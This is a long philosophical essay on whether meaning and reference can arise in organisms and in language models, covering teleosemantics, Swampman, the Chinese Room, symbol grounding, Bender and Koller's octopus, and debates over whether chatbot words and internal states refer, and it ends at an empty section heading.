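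In 1986 Dretske looked for a natural example of error in a bacterium. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide the bacteria down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above the bacteria can lead them up to water that kills them. This looks like a mistake, but we could describe the function of the magnets in two ways. They have failed if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

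Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error. He proposed that a state has a definite content only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. This requirement would exclude the bacteria, but it also seems to exclude inborn forms of perception in animals. He later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at how an organism uses a state or signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving helped earlier beavers survive when there was danger. This could be true even if most slaps were false alarms. Suppose that a dive uses 1 unit of energy, an escape is worth 50, and one slap in ten is a response to real danger. A beaver that always dives gains 10 × 50 − 100 = 400 units over 100 slaps. Natural selection could therefore favour diving even though the probability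 of danger given a slap is only 0.1, whereas Dretske required a probability of 1 for information.

Millikan treats honeybee dances in the same way. The direction and length of one part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, and the dance is false if there is no nectar there. Her theory also applies to Dretske's bacteria, which have no nervous system. Magnets like theirs helped their ancestors survive by leading them away from oxygen, so on Millikan's account the bar magnet really does cause an error.

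### What the frog sees

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are edible. Bergman notes that we might take the state behind this behaviour to mean that there is a fly, some food, or just something small, dark and moving. An air-gun pellet might also trigger the state, but it would be odd to say that the state means pellets.

On Millikan's theory it means food, because the frog's prey-catching system helped its ancestors only when there was food in front of them. Karen Neander held that it means something small, dark and moving. Natural selection could favour frogs whose eyes responded to those features, but not frogs whose eyes responded to nutritional value, because no frog's eyes ever did. Manolo Martínez argues for a content more like "fly", since belonging to a natural kind explains why the other properties go together. The three proposals differ over when the frog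 is wrong:

| Content of the frog's state | It snaps at a pellet | It snaps at an edible beetle | It snaps at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food (Millikan) | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A fly (Martínez) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage do snap at an experimenter's hand, so even on Neander's theory a frog can be in error.

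Paul Pietroski invented imaginary creatures called kimu to show what is wrong with Millikan's answer. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see something red, such as the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan's theory implies that the state means an absence of snorf. Yet some of these kimu may never have seen a snorf, and they would eagerly walk up to a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts what her theory implies and replies that a state need not represent what causes it.

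Pietroski's description of the kimu seems more natural, and Neander's theory agrees with it. She also argues that her account fits scientific explanations of vision, in which an animal detects surface features before anything deeper. But her theory covers only sensory states. A thought about tomorrow cannot be about its cause, because tomorrow has not happened yet.

The frog may not have a state with a single precise content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman compares this uncertainty to vagueness and argues that it need not extend to human beliefs. That seems reasonable, since a frog never has to distinguish flies from food in general. The theory would have a more serious problem if it could not determine whether a person was thinking about flies or food.

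Critics also doubt that selection can explain thoughts about quarks or democracy. Millikan answers that something new can get its function from the mechanism that produced it. An octopus on unfamiliar seabed may display a pattern no octopus has shown before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus there, because selection favoured the mechanism that produces camouflage. Learning might give new concepts their functions in a similar way, though nobody has worked this out in detail for a concept like democracy.

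### Swampman

The best-known objection to teleosemantics comes from a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987 while discussing his own theory. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance the particles form an exact physical copy of him. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to talk intelligently about philosophy. But he has no history of evolution or learning, so on the usual version of teleosemantics his brain states have no functions and aren't about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of naturalist philosophers in which this objection was the most important reason for not accepting the theory.

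Part of this result is easy to accept, since Swampman has never met Davidson's friends and so cannot remember them. It is much stranger to say that he steps round a tree without perceiving it. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, he also has sensations, and it is hard to see how he could have a sensation of red without it seeming to him that something is red.

Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman are mistaken, just as people in 1700 would have been mistaken to think that water could be something other than H₂O. They argue that something may be a belief because of its history. Biology already has categories that depend on history, such as offspring. An exact copy of a woman's daughter would not be that woman's offspring.

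David Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics describes what beliefs are in the actual world, so an imaginary creature with beliefs of another kind would not refute it. Peter Schulte objects that if Swampman could have beliefs without selection, then selection is not what having a belief consists in.

Other philosophers do not appeal to history. For Bence Nanay, a part of an organism has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes would then have functions from the start, and his perceptions could have content. Critics have attacked this theory of functions, but it shows that someone can explain content by biological functions without requiring the organism to have a past.

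Even on the historical theory, Swampman might soon gain content. If learning can create functions, his brain states would begin to acquire them as he learned from what he did. But in his first minute he would behave just as Davidson would have, and it seems arbitrary to say that only Davidson could have seen the tree. Swampman is therefore a good reason to doubt that past selection is the only source of content, but not to think that content requires neurons.

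### How simple can it be?

Burge thinks teleosemantics attributes content too widely. He argues that we should attribute representations to an organism only if they help to explain its psychology, and that they explain nothing about plants or bacteria. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations. Nicholas Shea's theory is a little more demanding and requires, among other things, that more than one kind of input can produce the same result. A plant meets this requirement if it closes its flowers in response to changes in either temperature or light, but not if it responds only to temperature.

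Schulte shows that a defender of teleosemantics can adopt Burge's stricter standard, on which content requires the ability to keep track of what stays constant as sensory input changes. For example, when a friend walks away, her image on your retina shrinks, but you still see her as the same height. By this standard, bacteria with magnets probably have no content. But even this standard does not require neurons, and an engineer could build a camera system that meets it.

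Teleosemantics therefore does not tie meaning to any particular material. Evolution gave functions to magnets in bacteria and to tail slaps on water, and some philosophers now apply the theory to trained neural networks. On the usual version, even having a brain is not enough, since Swampman has a complete human brain and no content. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories do not usually try to explain how anyone understands a meaning. Even if a bacterium can misrepresent where the oxygen is, it need not understand anything about oxygen.

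## Can a system that only manipulates symbols understand them?

A chatbot can answer questions about a story as well as most readers, but people disagree about whether this shows that it understands the story. John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program could never be enough for understanding, however good its answers were. In 1990, Stevan Harnad accepted much of this argument but thought a machine could understand words if it had learned, by sensing and acting, what some of them refer to.

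### The man in the room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale built to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could use general information about restaurants to answer that he did not.

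Searle imagined himself alone in a locked room, doing the computer's job. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters to other characters by their shapes. He doesn't know that one batch is a story about a hamburger, that another contains questions about the story, or that the characters he hands back are answers. Yet the answers are as good as a native speaker's.

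We can set out the argument like this:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then whenever that program runs, something understands Chinese.
2. The right program is running in the room.
3. The man in the room does not understand Chinese.
4. If the man does not understand Chinese, then nothing in the room does.
5. Therefore, running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

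Almost everyone accepts the third premise. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

### Could the whole room understand?

The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, rejects premise 4. According to this reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stock of characters and his scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. In the same way, a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although no single neuron in the speaker's brain does.

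Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this doesn't rule out that something inside him understands it. Suppose someone tells him in Chinese that his house is on fire. He gives a suitable reply in Chinese, but if we ask him in English what he heard, he can't tell us. A defender of the systems reply can say that his head now contains two systems, and that we can't find out what one understands by asking the other.

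Searle considers this possibility and replies that the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". That is certainly all the man knows about the characters, but the dispute is about whether the Chinese system knows more. Searle also objects that if input, output and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. This is less convincing, because a stomach can't answer questions about a story, as the Chinese system can.

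The system is also hard to imagine at a realistic scale. A language model does roughly two calculations per parameter to produce each token. If a model had 100 billion parameters and the man did one calculation a second, he would need over 6,000 years to produce a single token. Intuition is a poor guide to a system this large, even if we feel sure that a man, a rule book and some scraps of paper do not together understand Chinese.

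Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, agrees that Searle cannot conclude that the whole system lacks understanding just because the man does. He thinks the argument still requires anyone who believes that the system understands to explain how it does so when the part that handles the symbols does not. This seems right. The Chinese Room shows that good answers are not enough to prove that a system understands, though it does not prove that the system understands nothing.

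### Robots and water pipes

The man who memorised the rules would give a perfectly good reply in Chinese to a warning that his house was on fire, but he would stay inside. This suggests that the system lacks a connection between words and action. The robot reply is to add that connection by putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that people who give this reply accept his conclusion, since they agree that a program needs something added to it before it can understand.

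Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. This answer relies on premise 4 again, and Harnad, in *Language writ large* (2025), identifies a further weakness. Searle can take a program's place because the program is the same whatever runs it. But he can't become a camera or a leg by following rules, so he can't take the place of the whole robot and report that it doesn't understand. His answer also depends on hiding from him what the symbols are connected to. If he could see the camera's pictures, and the same character arrived whenever a hamburger came into view, he would begin to learn Chinese.

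Defenders of the brain-simulator reply reject premise 2 because they think Schank's program was the wrong one. They propose a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she understands a story. If we deny that a machine running this program understands Chinese, it seems we should deny that she does too. Searle then imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in her brain. The answers come out in Chinese, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. A defender can again say that the whole system understands them. Searle thinks this is absurd, so he needs to explain what a brain has that the pipes lack.

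### The brain's causal powers

According to Searle, a brain has the causal power to produce intentionality, whereas a program describes only the form of what the brain does. He compares understanding to photosynthesis and lactation, which depend on particular chemical processes. A computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, and a simulated fire does not burn down the neighbourhood.

He allows that things other than neurons could have this power. Martians might understand things with brains made of something else, and engineers could build a machine that thinks if they duplicated the relevant powers. He therefore rejects the strongest version of the nervous-system view, though he is stricter than Freeman, who thought digital hardware might be enough.

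The comparison with fire is not decisive. A simulated fire is not hot, but a computer that simulates someone doing long division gets the real answer. Much depends on whether understanding is more like burning or more like dividing. Searle would reply that the computer doesn't know that "4" means four. That is true of a pocket calculator, but we are trying to find out whether it is also true of more complicated machines.

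The Chinese Room also doesn't particularly support Searle's claim about biology. If a program is not enough, the missing ingredient might be chemistry, but it might also be sensors, a history of learning or the kind of causal structure that integrated information theory describes. Searle says that any machine with intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. This is trivial, as he says, because it means only that the machine must be able to produce what the brain produces. He doesn't say which features of the brain make this possible, so an engineer could not use his criterion to check whether a machine has intentionality.

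The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* discusses Searle's later restatement of his argument as a derivation from axioms: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form is not enough for content, so programs are not enough for minds. A program printed on paper is only form, but a running computer is a physical process whose states cause one another and can respond to events outside it. The axioms therefore do not settle whether the computer can have content.

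### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself. He defined a symbol system as a set of physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, combined by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. Someone can interpret the whole set systematically, but the rules do not use that interpretation.

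Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese with nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. If she already speaks another language, the task is very hard but perhaps possible. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, relying on their first language and their knowledge of the world. The readers on another planet who worked out the English word "planet" from physics books had the same advantages. If she has no first language, Harnad thinks the task is impossible, because each definition uses more words she doesn't know, and looking those up only leads her to others.

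Harnad's solution begins with our abilities to tell two horses apart and to recognise each of them as a horse. To tell them apart, he thought, we compare internal copies of the patterns they produce on our senses. These copies are not enough for recognising a horse, because views of horses shade into views of mules and donkeys. We also need a detector that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from whatever we might confuse them with. Some detectors may be innate, but we have to learn most of them. Once a learner has attached the word "horse" to such a detector, the word is grounded, and she can use it to learn other words from definitions. If she can also recognise stripes, she can learn what a zebra is by hearing that it looks like a horse with stripes.

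Harnad suggested that neural networks might learn these features. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that he aimed his problem only at symbolic AI, whereas Searle's argument also applies to neural networks. But in *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) argues that language models have the problem too, because a computer that calculates with vectors is still manipulating symbols by rules that ignore their meaning.

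### How many words have to come from experience?

Harnad and his colleagues tried to find out how few words a learner would need to ground directly before she could learn the rest from a dictionary. A tiny dictionary shows how they did it:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| Pony | A small horse |
| Horse | A large animal |
| Large | Not small |
| Small | Not large |
| Animal | A creature |
| Creature | An animal |

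No definition uses "pony", so we can remove it. No remaining definition then uses "horse", so we can remove that too. The other four words form two circles, "large" with "small" and "animal" with "creature". A learner has to know one word from each circle. If she knows "small" and "animal", she can work out "large" and "creature", then "horse", and finally "pony". Two words are therefore enough, and 2 × 2 = 4 pairs would work. In any dictionary where every word has a definition, a set of words is enough to define all the others exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle.

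*Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013) reported that removing words in this way leaves about 10 per cent of a dictionary, which the paper called the Kernel. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) analysed four dictionaries, ranging from the Cambridge International Dictionary of English, with 47,147 words, to Merriam-Webster, with 248,466. The Kernel was 7 per cent of the Cambridge dictionary, 8 per cent of Longman's, and 12 per cent of both Merriam-Webster and WordNet. The smallest sets of words that could define all the others were about 15 per cent of the Kernel, or 1 per cent of the whole dictionary. Each dictionary has a huge number of these minimal sets, and Harnad usually gives their size as about 1,000 words.

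These figures probably understate what a learner would need. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word, left out words such as "if" and "is", and ignored word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would count as the same definition. They say that a minimal set would be enough in principle but not necessarily in practice.

The kinds of words in these sets also complicate Harnad's theory. About half of a minimal set comes from the Core, a large group of words within the Kernel that are linked by their definitions. People learn Core words early and use them often, but on average these words are no more concrete than words outside the Kernel, so many may be hard to teach by pointing. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues answer that people can learn even a word like "misfortune" from examples, though they think we are more likely to learn such words from definitions.

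The studies show that nobody could learn a language from definitions alone, but the researchers assumed, and did not show, that the first words must come from sensing and acting. Language models train not only on definitions but also on stories, arguments and instructions, which may contain patterns that a dictionary lacks.

### Harnad on language models

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) wrote that language models are "cheating". A learner grounds a word directly by finding out through trial and error what to do with a kind of thing, such as which mushrooms to eat, so having a camera is not enough. She grounds a word indirectly through a definition in words that are already grounded for her. Harnad says that a language model can do neither, and that it matches human answers only because it has vast numbers of sentences by people whose words were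 grounded. He accepts that it can still teach someone a new word, as a dictionary can, if she already understands the words in its explanation.

A critic suggested to Harnad that language models are grounded indirectly in other people's experience, like a blind person who learns about colour from people who can see. Harnad replied that the blind person connects what she hears with her own experience of the world, while a model trained only on text has no such experience.

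*Language writ large* says that ChatGPT does not understand, but also that nobody understands how it does what it does. The paper adds that understanding a sentence feels like something, and that a chatbot has no such feeling. It admits that it cannot explain why a robot able to do everything people do would also need feelings.

Even if this is cheating, the model may still come to understand something, just as a student who begins by memorising answers may come to understand the subject. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that we cannot tell whether a model understands from its successes or failures, and that researchers have to examine what happens inside it. In one experiment she describes, researchers edited a model's internal record of Pierre Curie so that his field was medicine. The model's predictions about his professional achievements then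 changed to match. This suggests that it was not just retrieving a separate stored answer to each question, although it does not show that the model's states were about Curie himself. Pavlick says she is deliberately defending a minority view and that the debate is still open.

Harnad also seems to ask more of a robot than his own argument requires. He wants it to be indistinguishable from a person in everything it can say and do. But in his account of dictionaries, a learner needs only about 1,000 grounded words to begin learning the rest from definitions. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, Harnad (2025) says that a robot that has learned some categories for itself and also uses a language model would be like a toddler with a dictionary. Toddlers understand some words long before they can do everything adults can, so a robot might too.

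### Müller's paradox

Müller argues that a computer could never acquire meanings just by computing. If its symbols already mean something to it, their meaning was there before the computing began and must come from somewhere else. If its symbols mean nothing to it, it has no beliefs, desires or attention, because all of these are about something. Müller thinks it could never give its symbols a meaning without them. If the mind is a computer, at least some of its meanings must therefore be innate.

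The second half of the argument needs more support, which Müller finds in Putnam's later work. People's uses of the word "gold" are causally connected to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Müller thinks the word refers to the metal partly because speakers want to refer to it. A system that only manipulates symbols wants nothing, so it has no way to select the right connection. He thinks Searle even made things too easy for the man in the room, who understands the English rules, knows that Chinese is a language and may want to learn it. Müller suggests that people have something that is not computation, and that desire is a good candidate.

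Teleosemantics offers another way to select the right connection. The child in Dretske's example did not first have to intend her internal state to refer to birds, because learning gave that state the function of indicating them. Evolution must also have produced the first creatures with desires from ancestors that had none. Müller could reply that evolution is not computation, but he would then have to explain why selection can produce meaning in living things while training cannot produce it in a program. His argument is more convincing about a program with fixed rules than about one that training has changed in response to its successes and failures.

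### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case about language models. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, although it has never seen what they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place.

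The octopus can manage small talk. But then the islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it worked. Later she writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and she asks for advice. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail because it doesn't know what words like "coconut" and "bear" refer to. They gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, an early language model, and its replies weren't useful.

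Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and they can explain how to build a catapult. Unlike the octopus, which had read only two people's messages, they have trained on enormous amounts of text, including advice about bears, and usually on human feedback and images as well. But Bender and Koller meant the octopus to illustrate the limits of language models, and their example was too pessimistic about the practical questions these models could answer.

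Their main claim was that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between what people say and what they intend to communicate, because it receives only what people say. A system that gives good advice about bears does not refute this, since it might have learned which advice goes with which message without connecting either to bears. Newman's objection also gives some reason to think that patterns among words cannot determine what the words are about.

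But Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would fail because it had not learned what the words meant. Now that chatbots can answer such questions, either the chatbots have learned some of that meaning or a system can answer the questions without it. If Bender and Koller choose the second option, they can no longer use failure on such questions as evidence that a system lacks meaning. Searle never had this problem, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers would be perfect.

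## Do a language model's words and internal states refer to anything?

Suppose a chatbot tells a student that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Most people would call this a mistake, since Kurt Gödel proved it. But the sentence is false only if the chatbot's word "Peano" refers to Peano. If the word refers to nobody, the sentence is neither true nor false, and the student creates the mistake herself by reading it as English. Philosophers disagree about whether the word refers to Peano, and about whether anything inside the model does.

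### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) compare two ways the same sentence might appear. At a picnic, ants crossing the sand happen to form the shape of "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. The ants' pattern means nothing, although someone could read it. Luke has said something false about Peano, even if all he has ever read about him is one short article that contained this error. Like Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen hold that Luke's word refers to Peano because its history leads back through the article to Peano himself, not because of what Luke believes.

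A model trained on the same article gets a name with the same history. Sceptics argue that a model receives only strings of symbols, which do not by themselves determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in training text are more than strings, because people wrote them to talk about things. The model has no information about the name's history, but Luke is wrong about it too, since he thinks the name leads back to whoever found the proof.

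They also imagine Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to use the screen and wrote about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. This suggests that a lack of sensory contact doesn't by itself prevent a model's words from referring. But Izzy has a human brain and can want to get out, so anyone who thinks reference requires desires or intentions can accept that Izzy's words refer and still deny that the model's do.

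Mandelkern and Linzen discuss whether a model's words refer, leaving aside whether the model itself refers to people as a speaker does. They think the answer depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose words it uses. They take chatbots' ability to converse in ordinary ways as some evidence that it does, but not as proof.

### Two models on two planets

Putnam's Twin Earth shows what this view implies. Suppose engineers on Earth train a model on English books printed before 1750, when nobody knew what water was made of. Engineers on Twin Earth, where people use "water" for XYZ, train a model on their own books, which contain exactly the same strings. Both teams start from the same random parameters and use the text in the same order. Training depends only on the strings, so every adjustment is the same and the finished models are identical.

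If reference comes from history, the Earth model's "water" refers to H₂O and the other model's refers to XYZ. If someone mixed up the two disks, nobody could tell from the models alone which was which. We would therefore be unable to discover what a model's words refer to by examining the model alone, however thoroughly. This is strange but not absurd, since a perfect forgery can be physically identical to a genuine banknote, and externalists already accept the same result for Oscar and his counterpart.

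Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use a similar pair to argue for the opposite conclusion. They imagine a community that writes the same strings as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would have the same parameters as one trained on English, so they argue that models respond to patterns that go with meaning, but not to meaning itself. An externalist can answer that Oscar's brain doesn't respond to the difference between H₂O and XYZ either. This answer is less convincing when the meanings are very different. A child who heard people call sand "water" would have different experiences from ours and so develop a different brain, whereas a model trained only on text would be the same.

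What a model's words refer to may depend on more than the history of its training text. Suppose someone takes the Earth model to Twin Earth, where a woman asks it whether the water in her well is safe. It answers, "Boil the water first." We would naturally say that the model has taken over her word along with its reference, as a person answering her would. If only the training text counted, the advice would be about a liquid that her planet doesn't have. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has a single vector for "Muhammad", so when it tells a customer of that name his credit score, it might be referring to a famous boxer. If the customer's own messages also count as part of the name's history, the name can refer to him. But we then have to explain why the model's word continues one earlier use and not another, which we usually explain in people by what they intend.

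### Is history enough?

Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not generally explain its reference, even for people. Every sample of water that anyone has drunk or pointed at contained oxygen, so the history of "water" leads back to oxygen as well as to H₂O. That history can explain why our word doesn't refer to XYZ, which was never on Earth, but not why it doesn't refer to oxygen. Ostertag doubts that deferring to chemists would solve this, because they don't use the word only for pure H₂O. They also ask for glasses of drinking water, and what they count as water in the laboratory depends on the experiment.

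He is right that history alone can't explain how a word first comes to refer to water rather than oxygen. But Luke doesn't have to settle what "Peano" refers to, because earlier speakers already did, and perhaps a model doesn't have to either. The more important question is how a word keeps its reference when a new user picks it up. On Kripke's account, the new user must intend to keep the reference the same. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you got the name from people who were talking about the emperor, but you use it to refer to an aardvark. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't depend on deferring to other speakers, but he doubts that either is true.

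Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention might require very little, since small children refer to things without explicit thoughts about reference. Koch (2025) goes further in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. He assumes that models have no mental states like ours but argues that many of their words refer anyway, because the way they are trained on human text preserves reference. His argument is about what the words refer to, not what a model intends, and it covers names and a much wider class he calls paradigm terms.

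The aardvark example gives Koch some support. The aardvark's owner changed what "Napoleon" referred to by deciding to use the name differently. A system that cannot make such a decision might go on using the name as it found it. Perhaps we need intentions to explain how a word's reference changes, but not how it stays the same. Kripke would disagree, and this example alone doesn't show that he was wrong.

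*Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls Koch's strategy "needlessly controversial". *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication, but holds that its sentences can still be true or false because of the intentions behind the system's design. Railway announcements make this plausible, because a computer that joins recorded phrases can falsely announce that the 9.14 to Oxford is late, even though nobody intended that particular sentence. But engineers gave that computer explicit rules connecting its phrases to trains, and nobody gives a chatbot such a rule for connecting the name "Peano" to the mathematician.

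### Do words refer, or only people?

Baggio and Murphy (2024) reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They point out that the argument from history works best for names and for words such as "water". They think the histories of "democracy" and "love" ultimately lead back to concepts, not to things in the world. "Here" usually refers to wherever the speaker is, but it is unclear where a chatbot is. These limits are fair, but many of the claims people want to check in a chatbot's answers are about particular people, places and substances, so the argument would still matter if it applied only to those.

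They also raise a more basic objection, from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, that only people refer to things, not words. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give us the same kind of visual data, and the difference is in us, because we suspect that Luke meant something. But that cannot be the whole difference, because if we wrongly took the ants' trail for a message, the ants would still not have made a mistake about Peano, whereas Luke would have made one even if nobody read his text.

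Baggio and Murphy ask whether a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would have any philosophical importance. They think the answer is obvious, and presumably they mean no. A second model could be trained on the same sentences written by people. If there is a stronger case that the second model refers, then the origin of the text matters, as Mandelkern and Linzen say.

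Baggio and Murphy want to keep judging whether a model's statements are true. They worry that if "Peano taught in Bologna" means nothing when a model produces it, the sentence is false only under people's interpretations of it. They suggest we might count the character a model plays, instead of the model, as a member of our linguistic community. This fits how people talk to chatbots, but it is hard to see how a character could refer to anything if neither its words nor the system playing it can.

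### Five kinds of grounding

Even if a model's words inherit reference, its internal states may not be about anything. A printed book contains words that refer, but it has no states of its own that represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models do have such states. They first circulated their paper in 2023 and published the final version in 2026. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

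| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with something in the world | "Dog" with dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word with states that come from sensing or acting | "Dog" with a stored image of a dog |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Dog" with "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word with another's | Two people make sure they mean the same thing by "dog" |
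| Epistemic | A word with stored information | "Dog" with facts about dogs in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. Harnad connected the word "horse" to a detector, but we can still ask what makes the detector's state about horses. If he answered that horses set it off, Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that the detector's link to horses is the one that matters, not the word's link to the detector. They make an exception for words such as "and", which may get their whole meaning from the inferences people make with them.

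On their account, referential grounding requires that a state carry information about something, perhaps through a long causal chain, and that it was selected for carrying that information. They think text easily provides the information, and they suggest that a model is one more link in a kind of chain people already rely on. Few people have handled enriched uranium, for example, but most can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Selection is harder to show, since a model that learns to predict text might be selected only for tracking text.

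### What does feedback select for?

Their main argument concerns the training that follows pre-training. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Suppose a model gives "Turin" and "Bologna" a probability of 0.3 each when someone asks where Peano taught, and the raters prefer "Turin". In a simple version of the method, the penalty is

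−log [*r*₁ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂)],

where *r*₁ is the factor by which the preferred answer's probability has changed since this training began, and *r*₂ is the same factor for the rejected answer. At the start, both are 1 and the penalty is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If "Turin" rises to 0.45 and "Bologna" falls to 0.15, then *r*₁ is 1.5, *r*₂ is 0.5 and the penalty falls to −log 0.75, or about 0.29.

Raters judging accuracy prefer the answer "Turin" because Peano taught there. Training on their ratings therefore strengthens the internal states that help the model give answers that match the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. A state can have this function and sometimes fail to perform it, so a model that makes mistakes can still have states that refer.

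However, the formula contains no term for Turin or Peano, only for which answer the raters chose. If they all believed that Peano taught in Bologna, training would strengthen "Bologna". So training arguably selects states for tracking what raters will accept, not what is true. This resembles the dispute over whether a frog's state means food or something small, dark and moving. Children also learn partly from adults who are sometimes wrong, and we don't conclude that a child's thoughts are only about adults' opinions, but children can also check what they hear against the world. The argument that training selects states for tracking what is true is more convincing when the feedback comes from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works.

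The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a small part of training should decide whether a model's states are about anything, when pre-training produces most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether it has content are separate questions, since even simple animals can have states with content. The reply is reasonable, but their account has a surprising consequence. If pre-training alone, by an extraordinary coincidence, produced exactly the same parameters as a model that had also had feedback training, the two models would give the same answers, but some of the states that refer in one would not refer in the other.

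They also consider an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained one. Like Swampman, it would have no states that refer to anything, at least until it had some training of its own. These coincidences will never happen in practice. Companies routinely copy models, but a copy differs from Swampman because its parameters come from the original's training.

### The board inside the Othello model

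Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training may sometimes be enough. Many different sentences can describe the same situation, so a model can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their best example is a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello.

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between a new disc and one of their own already on the board, the trapped discs change to the player's colour. If Black opens by placing a disc on d3, the white disc on d4 turns black, but a transcript of the game records only "d3". Knowing the colour of every disc helps to predict which moves are legal, but transcripts don't include the colours.

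In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on such transcripts without giving it the rules or a board. It learned to make legal moves almost every time. They then trained a small second network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the model's internal vectors, and it was usually right. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the model encoded the board more simply than it had seemed, recording whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

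A probe might find information that the model never uses, so both teams also changed the internal record. When Nanda's team edited the vectors so that one of the opponent's discs counted as the current player's, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is much better evidence than the probe alone because it shows that the record affects the model's predictions.

Later work has both supported and complicated this result. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found a similar record of the board, along with an estimate of the players' skill, in a model trained on chess games. The same year, to test how coherent such records are, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on New York taxi journeys until it almost always gave valid directions. But the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and it did much worse when they forced it to take detours. A model can therefore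 predict well without having an accurate record of the situation.

It is also unclear what the Othello record is about. Li's team generated most of its games by computer, so those games had no physical discs. The record might be about the positions of an abstract game, or about whatever decides which string can come next. Newman's objection also applies, because any other system with the same structure would fit the record equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the transcripts came from Othello, not some other system. They also think that theories of content used in science need not remove every such uncertainty. Ordinary text has few rules as strict as those of a board game. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pre-training may give models states about the world in limited domains.

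### Are images and bodies enough?

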